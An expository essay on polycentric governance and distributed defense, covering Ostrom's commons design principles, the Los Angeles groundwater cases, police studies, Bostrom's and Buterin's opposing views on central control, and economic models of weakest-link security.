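# Polycentric governance of shared defense: when overlapping authorities can coordinate without a single controller

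## What polycentric governance is and which two positions it sits between

In polycentric governance, many formally independent decision centers with real authority and overlapping responsibilities adjust to one another under shared rules. The textbook example is a large metropolitan area with its cities, counties and special districts. No single office runs the region, but the agencies sign contracts with one another, compete, and take disputes to a body that can settle them. The opposite is a single controller that sets, monitors and enforces all the rules in a field.

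Political scientists developed the idea of polycentric governance for city government and later for fisheries, forests and groundwater. It matters for security because protection against cyberattacks, misuse of biology and dangerous AI systems comes largely from separate actors who each defend their own systems and sometimes help others. This pattern is called distributed defense. People disagree about how much central power it needs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technologies may require far stronger monitoring than any that exists today. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, restated a case for spreading protective technology widely and distrusting whoever holds central power. Polycentric governance is a possible middle path between these positions.

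### Many centers under shared rules

The word "polycentric" seems to come from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. His 1951 essays contrasted order directed through a chain of command with order in which many independent elements adjust to each other within general rules. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), by Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, applied the word to American cities. Reformers at the time complained of "too many governments and not enough government" and wanted to merge them into one regional body, which the three men nicknamed Gargantua. They answered that the overlap might hide a working order. In the paper, "polycentric" means only that there are many formally independent centers of decision. Whether those centers also form a system is a factual question for each case. It depends on whether they take each other into account when they compete,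 make contracts and joint undertakings, and use some means of mediation when they clash.

That test distinguishes polycentric governance from fragmentation. A dozen towns along a river are fragmented if each discharges its sewage below its own boundary, where the people affected have no vote in that town. If the towns share the cost of a treatment plant and accept a common court for disputes, they begin to function as a system without merging.

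In *Polycentricity* (1972), the political scientist Vincent Ostrom conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the rules, which do not make or enforce themselves. Any lasting order depends on some people's power to sanction others, so authority is unequal even in a polycentric order. An order is polycentric when many officials and bodies hold limited, fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change rules, and none of them has the final monopoly on legitimate force, which a single office holds in a monocentric system.

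Polycentric governance differs from delegation because its decision centers hold authority in their own right. When a ministry opens regional offices, the offices act on the ministry's authority, which the ministry can take back.

Ostrom had two main reasons for preferring divided authority. First, a command structure works well only if the person at the top knows everything and the subordinates obey perfectly. Real leaders get overloaded, and their subordinates distort reports to please them, so the leaders lose control. Second, if one body makes, applies and alters all the law, nobody can hold that body to the law, but separate bodies with veto powers can enforce limits on one another.

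Ostrom held that a polycentric system performs efficiently only if its units match the scale of the problems they handle, cooperate where joint work benefits them, and have some further arrangement for resolving conflicts among them. The 1961 article illustrates the problem of scale with Pasadena, which could not clear its own smog because the polluted air covered much more of southern California than the city did. County air pollution districts took on the task, and when these also proved too small, the state assumed a growing role. Ostrom also allowed that a mostly polycentric system can contain monocentric elements, so a network of independent organizations may still have one indispensable central office.

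Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent and shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, applied the idea to natural resources. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), she used the later phrase "multilevel, polycentric systems", which emphasizes smaller bodies nested inside larger ones. She also treated trust as central to explaining how people get out of situations where each does best by letting the others do the work.

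Scholars still disagree on what belongs in the definition. Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, set out a model that he later published with his doctoral advisor, Rebecca Gruby. It has two defining attributes. There must be multiple, overlapping decision-making centers with some degree of autonomy, and these must choose to act in ways that take account of one another, through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. Everything else is an enabling condition, something that helps a polycentric system deliver the benefits its admirers expect. Some of these conditions help it adapt:

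- the centers use diverse rules and methods;
- generally applicable rules and norms structure behavior across the system;
- the centers have links across scales, or other ways to deliberate and learn;
- mechanisms for accountability exist;
- so do several formal and informal ways to resolve conflict.

Centers should also exist at different levels and across jurisdictions, and the reach of their authority should match the boundaries of the problem. Another benefit Carlisle names is that redundancy lowers risk, because if one center fails, others may still be working.

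Shared rules thus help a polycentric system work in Carlisle's model, whereas Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, make an overarching set of rules part of the definition. Suppose independent security teams swap warnings as a courtesy but have no rules in common. Carlisle could call that polycentric and expect it to work poorly, while Aligica and Tarko would not call it polycentric. Their stricter definition suits questions of defense better, since a defender wants to know whether the others are obliged to do anything. Under either definition, calling a system polycentric doesn't mean it works well. A UC Davis essay on the concept warns against automatically assuming that polycentric systems are good, and argues instead for theories about which structures work in which settings.

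### Shared goods, free-riding and the eight design principles

Independent actors have trouble protecting something in common because of the kind of good it is. Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can keep out people who do not pay and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Both are true of a private good, such as a sandwich. With a public good, usually illustrated by national defense, nobody can exclude non-payers, and one person's consumption does not limit anyone else's, as Elinor Ostrom put it in summarizing Paul Samuelson's classic definition. A common-pool resource, such as fish or groundwater, is also hard or costly to fence off, but each user's take leaves less for the others.

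Both invite free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it. Ostrom and colleagues use defense as an example. If citizens neglect to build bomb shelters in wartime because they assume others will pay for protection, the country ends up with too little.

Suppose a security tool costs 100 to build and is worth 10 to each of twenty companies. Together they would gain 200, but a company that built it alone would pay 100 for a benefit of 10, so each waits for another to start. With a common-pool resource, users are tempted to take too much. Suppose a farmer gains 10 from pumping an extra load of groundwater, which does 20 of damage to the basin, spread evenly over twenty farms. He bears only 1 of the damage, so he pumps, and so do the other farmers.

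Taxation is the standard solution to the first problem, since a public agency can compel the beneficiaries to share the cost. Elinor Ostrom studied groups of users who had managed the second without an outside ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she drew eight design principles from cases of long-lasting self-government. The examples below use an imaginary village whose farmers share one irrigation canal.

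1. Clear boundaries, both of the resource and of the group entitled to use it. Forty named households have water rights, and a map shows where the canal begins and ends.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. Turns at the water are longer in the sandy fields, and a household that draws more water owes more days of repair work.
3. A say for those who live under the rules. The farmers vote each spring on the order of turns.
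4. Monitors who are users themselves or who answer to the users. The farmer with the next turn stands at the gate and sees whether his neighbor closes it on time.
5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious violations. A first theft of water brings a warning, a second a fine, a third the loss of a week's supply.
6. Quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts. A respected farmer hears disputes the same evening and charges nothing.
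7. Recognition of the right to organize. The provincial government leaves the village's rules standing.
8. Nested authorities, where the resource is part of a larger system. The village runs its own canal, and a federation of villages divides the river that feeds it.

The list describes what Ostrom found in the field, and a group that copies it may still fail. The people she studied lived off the resource and had reason to keep it going. An outside attacker has no such reason and never agreed to any rules, so it is uncertain whether the list applies to defense.

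### Bostrom's case for strong central monitoring

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and a drawn ball cannot be put back. His main example imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, some people would have evaded a ban on physics research, and no government could have cleared the world of glass.

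Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States have limited means of preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting in ways nearly everyone condemns. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

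Bostrom spends much of his argument showing why milder remedies fall short in the worst cases. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the idea, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind getting caught. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. If each could destroy a city, the combined damage would be unbearable.

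Better education or mental health care might halve that number, but he estimates that this would cut the risk from such a technology by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any tenfold band between 1 and 8,000 attackers, halving the group helps only when the threshold is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is about 8 percent of cases.

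Bostrom favors differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also lists targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers supply synthetic DNA instead of selling the synthesis machines to anyone. He argues that these gain time but do not solve a case in which building protection remains harder than causing destruction.

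A general ability to cope would therefore require two things. The first is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare mass destruction. As an extreme example, he describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software interprets the feed, and human officers review whatever it flags. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

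The second is global governance, because domestic surveillance does not address a state that gains by striking first, or billions of people who each benefit slightly from an activity whose combined effect is ruinous. A world government could be one form of this, but Bostrom asks only for cooperation between states that holds even when the incentive to defect is very strong.

His claims are conditional. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He deliberately leaves aside the dangers of surveillance and concentrated power, which he says any full assessment would have to weigh.

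### Buterin's case for decentralized defense

Buterin first made his argument in late 2023 in the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The position is called d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people and, among those, preferring the ones that do not give more power to a central authority.

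Buterin argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. When attack is easy, the likely outcomes are catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then keeps power. Decentralization therefore depends on people building defenses, such as air filtering and fast open-source vaccines against disease, more secure software against hacking, and better tools for judging information. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, filtered air has already slowed the virus. Without orders from any authority, 60 percent of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. That is enough to bring the number of people each case infects below one.

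His objection to central control is that the center is often itself a source of risk. He treats the "freedom tag" as the extreme form of such control and thinks milder forms, such as secrecy in biotechnology, are harmful too. His main evidence is Covid. He writes that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air, and that compulsory measures produced a political backlash. The pandemic's origin is contested. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from the safety rules they pass.

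Critics concerned with AI safety replied that defenses take decades to build and that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years. Buterin found this the most compelling objection and made some concessions. He supports legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI systems. He would also consider liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give everyone with a server a reason to secure it.

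If Buterin became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would accept a worldwide "soft pause", the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way to build it is to put a chip in industrial AI hardware that stops the machine unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign an approval every week. The approval would cover all machines or none, so nobody could quietly exempt particular ones. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop about five years later.

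Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technology to come first, and both accept that some dangers might justify coercion on a world scale. They disagree about what to do when defense does not keep up. Bostrom concludes that someone must be able to stop attackers before they act, because he doubts that defense can always keep up. Buterin doubts that people would stay safe under anyone with that power.

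### Standards, monitoring and sanctions

A polycentric arrangement takes something from each position. Like Buterin, Vincent Ostrom rejected a final monopoly on force, but he was closer to Bostrom in holding that no order lasts without enforceable rules. In a polycentric arrangement, several independent bodies would together have to do what a single controller does alone.

That work has three parts. Standards define what each participant must do, such as fix a known flaw by a deadline. Monitoring lets others learn whether the participant has done it. Sanctions penalize a breach through a fine, expulsion or the loss of customers. In the canal village, the spring vote sets the standard, the next farmer in line monitors, and the fines and lost turns are the sanctions. In a defense that spans companies and countries, an industry association might write the standard, a government agency might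 check compliance, and the power to punish might belong to a court, to buyers or to nobody. So for each real arrangement, one has to ask who performs each function and whether those performers all rely on one body for money, data or legal authority.

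## The water basins, police forces and later studies behind the theory

### Groundwater under Los Angeles

Elinor Ostrom's first case, the subject of her doctoral thesis, was the West Basin, an aquifer on the coastal edge of Los Angeles. Cities, water companies and factories all pumped from it. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) reproduces an account that puts the population at 250,000 people in 82,000 homes. By the 1940s users were pumping out far more water than was naturally replenished. The water table near the coast had dropped below sea level, and salt water was seeping in.

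The law rewarded pumping more, even though every pumper could see the danger. California allowed any landowner above an aquifer to draw from it. EDF (2018), an American environmental group, points out that this encourages a race to extract. Legal doctrine made the race worse by giving landowners a right to water for use on their own land, while a city or company that sold water elsewhere could claim only the surplus. Once the surplus was gone, a user who openly kept taking water for five years without being challenged in court could win a right to it. So a city that cut back to save the basin weakened its own legal claim, while neighbors who pumped more strengthened theirs.

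The Raymond Basin, inland around Pasadena, was the first to find a way to limit pumping. Pasadena sued the other pumpers in 1937, and the judge asked the state's water engineers to find out how much each user took and how much pumping the basin could sustain. Once they all had the same facts, the pumpers negotiated, and all but one agreed that everyone would cut back in proportion. The judge made the agreement binding in 1944, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 1949. After that, pumpers in other basins could guess how a court would rule, so they had less to gain from refusing to settle.

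Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin, which had hundreds of pumpers, and those inland had less to fear from salt than those on the coast. A lawsuit began there in 1945. The state's engineers recommended a limit of about 30,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), roughly a third of what users were taking. The users thought that would be ruinous, so they worked out a gentler limit. Their interim agreement of 1955 took effect only when the holders of 80 percent of the pumping rights had signed, so nobody who signed early risked cutting back alone. The final judgment of 1961 allowed about 64,000 acre-feet, and the region imported water to cover the gap. Ostrom wanted to know how the users managed to agree. In traditional histories, as the water blog Inkstain (2016) describes them, the communities were pumping too much, so they simply agreed to pump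 less and bring in Colorado River water.

Each settlement included a paid monitor, called a watermaster. The courts gave the job to the state's water department, the pumpers shared the cost, and each year the watermaster published how much each pumper had taken. Pumpers could therefore check that the others were keeping to their limits, and serious violations were rare.

Special districts, public bodies with a narrow task, did the work that no pumper would pay for alone. One bought imported water. Another taxed each unit pumped and spent the money on refilling the basin, while the county's flood control district injected fresh water through a line of wells near the shore to keep seawater out. In neighboring Orange County, which never divided its basin into fixed shares, a single district charges pumpers and uses the money to refill the aquifer.

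In the West Basin, the pumpers negotiated the standard, the watermaster monitored, and a judge could punish. In Ostrom's summary, which appears in Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014), the first steps came "in the shadow of a court order" but no outside authority imposed the solution. Yet when the city of Hawthorne refused to sign, the judge bound it to the agreement anyway. State law let residents create the districts and gave the districts the power to tax, and state engineers supplied the facts and the monitor. A group without such courts and laws could copy the agreement exactly and still have no way to enforce it on a party that refused to sign.

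### The Mojave, where the same approach failed

The Mojave River basins lie in the high desert northeast of Los Angeles. In the 1960s a new public body, the Mojave Water Agency, went to court to have the water rights divided. Many pumpers resisted, the agency dropped the case in the 1970s, and pumping continued without limits. The water users had the same state courts and much the same law as those in the successful basins, so the failure must have had other causes.

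One difference was that the agency's territory covered thousands of square miles and several basins whose users had little to do with one another, whereas the West Basin's users all drew on the same threatened aquifer. Interests also diverged more in the Mojave. Upstream pumpers could reduce the river's flow with little harm to themselves, and they had no advancing salt water to give them a reason to settle. Landowners who hoped for desert development cared more about getting imported water than about limits on pumping. The agency also drove the lawsuit, while in the Raymond and West Basins the large pumpers started the litigation and then did the bargaining.

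The Mojave eventually got pumping limits. Barstow, a downstream city, sued upstream users in 1990, and most pumpers accepted a settlement that the trial court adopted in 1996. In 2000 the California Supreme Court upheld the settlement for those who had agreed to it, but ruled that the trial court could not simply override the established rights of those who had not. Holdouts with old rights were therefore in a stronger legal position than Pasadena's opponents had been in the 1940s.

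### Police in Indianapolis and eighty metropolitan areas

In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University in Bloomington studied police forces to test the 1961 argument that public services didn't need a "Gargantua", or single metropolitan government. Reformers wanted to merge small forces into large ones because they thought big departments would be more professional and cost less per resident.

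The team began in Indianapolis. They compared Beech Grove, Lawrence and Speedway, three small independent towns with their own police, with adjoining city neighborhoods that had similar residents and housing but relied on the large Indianapolis force. They asked residents in both places whether they had been victims of crime, how fast officers came, and how they rated the service. Residents of the small towns generally reported better service.

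The researchers compared two poor, mostly Black suburbs of Chicago, each with a tiny police force, to similar neighborhoods in the city. Service was roughly comparable, although the city spent far more on policing its neighborhoods. The team also worked in St. Louis, and others repeated the design in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reported that no large centralized department in these studies had done better across the set of indicators than smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods.

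A later study of 80 metropolitan areas distinguished direct police services to residents, such as patrol and answering calls, from indirect services that support officers, such as radio dispatch and crime laboratories. The researchers found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, so the supposed waste from overlap was mostly absent. The most efficient areas had many separate departments on patrol and only a few bodies running dispatch and laboratories. Patrol officers benefit from knowing the streets, while a laboratory has expensive equipment that one small town could not use fully.

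The researchers matched neighborhoods on visible traits such as income, but people who choose a small town may differ in other ways, including how they feel about its police. Residents' reports are also a better measure of patrol than of police work against crimes that cross many jurisdictions, such as organized fraud, which a resident may never connect with the quality of the local force. The studies are good evidence that merging patrol forces did not bring the gains reformers promised, but weaker evidence about how a group of small forces copes with a capable opponent who moves among them.

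### Statistical tests of the design principles

Ostrom drew her eight design principles from a modest number of cases. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested them against 91 studies published after her book, scoring each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

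They then took 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded, wherever the original study gave enough information, whether each principle was in force and whether the community succeeded in managing its resource over the long term. A case supports a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. They split three of the principles in two, which makes eleven features.

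| Feature | Communities with it that succeeded | Communities without it that succeeded | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Clear boundaries of the user group | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
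| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Cheap ways to resolve conflict | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 2.8 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 2.2 |
| Recognized right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 2.2 |
| Nested authorities | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

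For every feature, at least twice as many cases support it as contradict it. Having monitors helped, but the difference was clearer when cases were compared by whom the monitors answered to. In one Nepalese forest, households paid and supervised the guards. In another, local authorities paid the guards, residents did not oversee them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

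Nested authorities ranked last, which is a difficulty for the theory because this principle is the closest of the eight to polycentric governance. It was also the only feature whose link with success narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, since an association that strong would occur by chance 6.5 percent of the time. Cox and colleagues did not analyze large systems that reach beyond a community, and they say they are uncertain whether the principles apply at other scales.

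The way the cases were chosen also weakens the result. The reviewers searched academic databases and the library of Ostrom's own workshop, so they found only communities that scholars had chosen to write about. When their reading of a case differed from its author's, they accepted the author's. Many authors did not mention every principle, and only 22 of the 77 cases had usable information on whether benefits matched contributions. If authors tend to mention a principle when it helps explain the outcome, the counts will overstate the support for it.

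The condition of a resource can also affect how people govern it. One statistical study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble. Similarly, a community that gets along well may find it easy to write clear rules and appoint trusted monitors, but might have looked after its resource without them.

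Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases, which were irrigation systems, fisheries or forests. Three people coded each case. The study used a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the record showed no trouble with conflict or trust, and 39 cases met it. The successful communities had on average 8.7 of the 11 features, and the others had 4.3. Among communities with fewer than six features, 30 percent of the irrigation systems and 20 percent of the forests succeeded, but none of the fisheries did.

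Baggio and colleagues concluded that the presence or absence of any single principle explains very little, and that success depends on combinations of principles that vary with the resource. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay put, such as forests. Rules that fit local conditions and a fair match between what people put in and what they take out mattered everywhere.

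Because their test uses the same communities, it is a check on the earlier coding, and they found enough disagreement to call for better coding guidelines. For 13 of the 20 fisheries, the sources also did not show whether the monitors were accountable to anyone.

### How polycentric systems decay

The principles describe single communities that manage one resource. Research on whole polycentric systems is younger, and its results are more mixed. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) found 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020 and studied 112 of them closely. About half of the articles assessed performance. Many reported that polycentric arrangements helped people use resources sustainably or adapt to change, often only if the centers had effective ways to coordinate. Others found arrangements that were ineffective or made matters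 worse.

Three of the four people who wrote that review, Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel, had earlier written *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020). It describes six ways a polycentric system can go wrong through its ordinary working, without any outside shock.

- Structural inequities. Taking part in many forums costs time and money, so well-funded groups attend more of them and shape the rules. At least seven articles in the 2023 review describe how marginalized groups can be left out, and at least four describe openings for powerful actors to steer the system toward private gain.
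- Incremental bias. Many centers adjusting to one another tend to produce small changes, even when a problem calls for a large one. One study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef found that small, unintended changes had left its governance less able to cope.
- High complexity. Citizens and even officials lose track of who does what. At least a dozen articles link polycentric governance to higher costs of coordination, though others found savings where agencies and local users pooled what they knew.
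- Deep structural fissures. Lasting divisions between groups harden into rival sets of organizations. The 2023 review found no evidence in its sample that polycentric governance leads to intractable conflict, so this pattern has less behind it than the others.
- Coordination failures. Centers leave gaps between their responsibilities, or each waits for another to act. One study of dispersed authority found that it did not help people adapt when the centers lacked good ways to exchange information.
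- Lack of normative clarity. The participants never settle what the system is for, so nobody can show that it is failing. Weak accountability, which at least eight articles report, makes this harder to correct.

Their example of a persistent poor performer is US health policy. The federal government insures older people through Medicare and shares the cost of Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, with the states. Employers buy private insurance for most workers, and hospitals, insurers and professional bodies each have their own rules. The country spends a larger share of its income on health than other rich countries do, yet its people die younger on average and millions have no insurance.

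Reform has mostly added layers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created new insurance marketplaces and expanded Medicaid but left the employer system in place. Two years later the Supreme Court made the Medicaid expansion optional for states, so poor adults' coverage came to depend on their state. Each center has defenders who can block changes that would harm their interests, and a patient with a complaint may have trouble working out which center is responsible.

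There is little evidence on whether a single controller would have done better. McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel acknowledge that few studies directly compare polycentric systems with other kinds. More studies of the usual sort would not help much. The 2023 review found that most are single case studies, that researchers picked cases that interested them, and that most studies cover two years or less, so they can miss the decline of a system that looks adaptive.

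The few long-term studies are more informative. One followed the lobster fisheries of Maine and Nova Scotia. In Maine, fishers could change the rules based on how earlier rules had worked. In Nova Scotia that feedback was weaker, and the governance system declined.

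## Whether rules made for commons work against outside attackers

Maine lobster fishers could see how a rule had worked and then improve it, partly because lobsters do not look for ways around rules. Outside attackers do, and they often live beyond the reach of any local court. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes people in nearly the opposite position. They farmed the same plots year after year and expected their children to inherit them, so a reputation for keeping promises was valuable. Even there, reputation and shared norms were not enough, and all the long-lasting groups also invested in monitoring and punishment.

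### The eight principles, one at a time

Suppose some hospitals, utilities and software companies agree to fix known flaws promptly, warn one another about attacks and clean up infected machines. Each of Ostrom's principles could govern how these defenders behave, how their attackers behave, or neither.

1. Clear boundaries. A membership list settles who receives warnings and who owes work, so this principle governs the defenders. In a commons it also has to stop outsiders, because anyone who can walk in may take the benefit or wreck the resource. An attacker on a network needs no admission, and the network has no obvious edge. Shackelford (2019), in *Governing the Internet of Everything*, went through the list for internet-connected devices and found that only some of the principles apply. He called boundaries problematic because devices link up into smart homes and eventually smart cities,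 and he suggested splitting the network into small communities whose members could trust one another.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. This also governs the defenders. Ostrom's Spanish irrigation systems lie close together but have different rules. Alicante, where a dam has stored water since 1594, auctions it on Sunday mornings, while Valencia has no such store and lets farmers draw water in a fixed order. Defenders need the same latitude, since a hospital cannot switch off a scanner for an update as easily as a shop can restart a till. But rainfall does not react to irrigation rules, whereas attackers move to whatever the rules leave open, so defenders will have to revise theirs more often.
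3. A say for those who live under the rules. This governs only the defenders. Members who help to write a duty know whether they can carry it out, and they can learn from experience which duties they can enforce.
4. Monitoring. Defenders have to check on one another and also watch for intruders. Checking on members is harder than in the canal village, because no company sees by accident whether another has fixed a flaw. In Ostrom's cases, catching a rule-breaker stopped the offense, showed him that others would also get caught, and cost him a fine and some of his reputation. Catching an unidentified intruder usually only stops the offense.
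5. Graduated sanctions. Among members, a small penalty reminds someone who means to stay, while a heavy fine on a person in difficulty may breed resentment. An attacker has no standing in the group to protect, so a mild first penalty would simply make the first attack cheap.
6. Quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts. These govern the defenders. Ostrom pointed out that even a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day's work leaves open whether a child counts, or whether four hours is a day. A duty to fix flaws "promptly" will cause the same arguments.
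7. Recognition of the right to organize. This governs neither defenders nor attackers but the government above them. If a government treated the exchange of attack data between rival companies as collusion, the group would collapse however good its rules were.
8. Nested authorities. These divide the work among the defenders. A company can clean its own laptops, an industry group can warn about a campaign against the whole industry, and a national agency can deal with a foreign state.

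Four of the principles apply fully to defense against outside attackers: a say in the rules, conflict resolution, the right to organize and nesting. They concern only defenders and governments, so it doesn't matter that the attacker never agreed to them. Boundaries, local fit and monitoring apply only in part, because an adversary who adapts makes each harder to maintain. Graduated sanctions work among members but not against attackers. The principles can therefore help defenders do their own part well, but none of them would restrain an attacker.

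### How separate efforts add up to a defense

How much the defenders' good conduct achieves depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities in 1983, and Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems, illustrating them with city walls. With total effort, the city's safety depends on all the builders' combined work. With a weakest link, it depends on the lowest stretch of the wall, and so on the builder who does least. With a best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters. In computing, volunteers who search a shared program for flaws contribute to a total effort. A neglected machine that gives access to a whole network is a weakest link, and a fix that one team writes and everyone copies is a best shot.

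In an example based on Varian's model, two companies share a system, and each additional 1 spent removes 1 percent of the remaining risk of failure. A failure would cost the larger company 1,000 and the smaller one 400. On its own, the larger company would spend until the risk fell to 10 percent, because beyond that point spending another 1 would reduce its expected loss by less than 1. The smaller company would stop at 25 percent. Under total effort or best shot, the smaller company free-rides on the larger one's spending, and the risk settles at 10 percent, although 7 percent would be best for the two together.

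When security depends on the weakest link, the larger company gains nothing by doing more than the smaller one. The risk stays at 25 percent, although the best level for the pair would be 14 percent. Varian showed that when security depends on total effort, a fine can bring the risk to its best level if it falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply and equals the others' losses. With a weakest link, both companies must make an effort, so a court needs to set a standard of due care and charge the losses to whoever fell short of it.

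A larger group is more likely to include someone who cares a great deal about security, which helps under total effort, but also someone for whom security is very expensive, which hurts under a weakest link. If all the members were identical, a weakest-link group would have no shortfall, because any member's slacking would bring the whole system down. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. So when one hospital's poor security endangers a network, the cause may be a lack of money or staff, and lending it an engineer may help more than fining it.

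Even careful defenders sometimes fail. If each of 10 defenders is secure with probability 0.95, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With 100 defenders it is about 0.006. For a group of 100 to have a 0.60 chance, each member would have to cut its probability of failure to a tenth, from 0.05 to 0.005.

If a breach instead harms only the defender who suffers it, a group of 100 will lose about five defenders on average and keep 95 percent of what it protects. The chance that more than ten fall is about 1 percent, and adding members no longer increases the average loss. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats the weakest link as the extreme case of a broader class of "weaker-link" goods, and most real networks probably lie somewhere between the two cases. Defenders can move toward the safer case by separating their systems and keeping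 backups, so that a breach in one place does not spread.

Both calculations assume that defenders fail independently, but an attacker will try to make them fail together. If all 100 defenders use the same software, one flaw may let an attacker into every system at once. An attacker can also keep trying, and a defender with an independent 0.95 chance of withstanding each attempt has only about a 0.60 chance of withstanding ten.

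### Penalties for members and for attackers

A penalty deters someone who weighs gains and losses if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a member of the group saves 100 by neglecting a duty. The others catch him 30 percent of the time, and he then loses 450 in fines and lost business. His expected loss is 135, so he does better by complying, as he would whenever the chance of getting caught was above about 22 percent.

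Suppose an outsider gains 1,000 from an attack. Investigators identify him 1 percent of the time, and he then faces a loss of 10,000. His expected loss is only 100, so he expects to profit. To make the attack unprofitable, the defenders would have to raise the chance of identifying him above 10 percent or the penalty above 100,000. Private defenders can do little about either, because finding and punishing a criminal abroad usually takes police, courts and the cooperation of another government. The calculation also doesn't apply to the attackers who worry Bostrom most, those who do not mind getting caught.

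Defenders have more control over what the attacker gains. If better security cuts the chance of success to one in twenty and each attempt costs the attacker 60, he spends 60 to win 50 on average, and the attack loses money even if nobody identifies him. Varian's model, in which the chance of a breach depends on the difference between the attacker's and defender's efforts, leads to a similar conclusion. If effort costs the defender less relative to his stake than it costs the attacker relative to his, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender must spend to his limit and the attacker continues.

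### Secrecy, infiltration, speed and irreversible mistakes

The canal village loses nothing by posting the order of turns at the gate. But if defenders publish a rule that members must fix a serious flaw within 30 days, attackers learn how long they are likely to be able to exploit it. Keeping the rule secret is also a problem, because members cannot hold one another to rules they cannot see. A partial solution is to publish the duty and hide the details. *Polycentric Defense* (Coyne and Goodman, 2020) mentions LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thieves know that the device exists but cannot easily tell which cars have it, so it deters them from stealing any car, including those without one.

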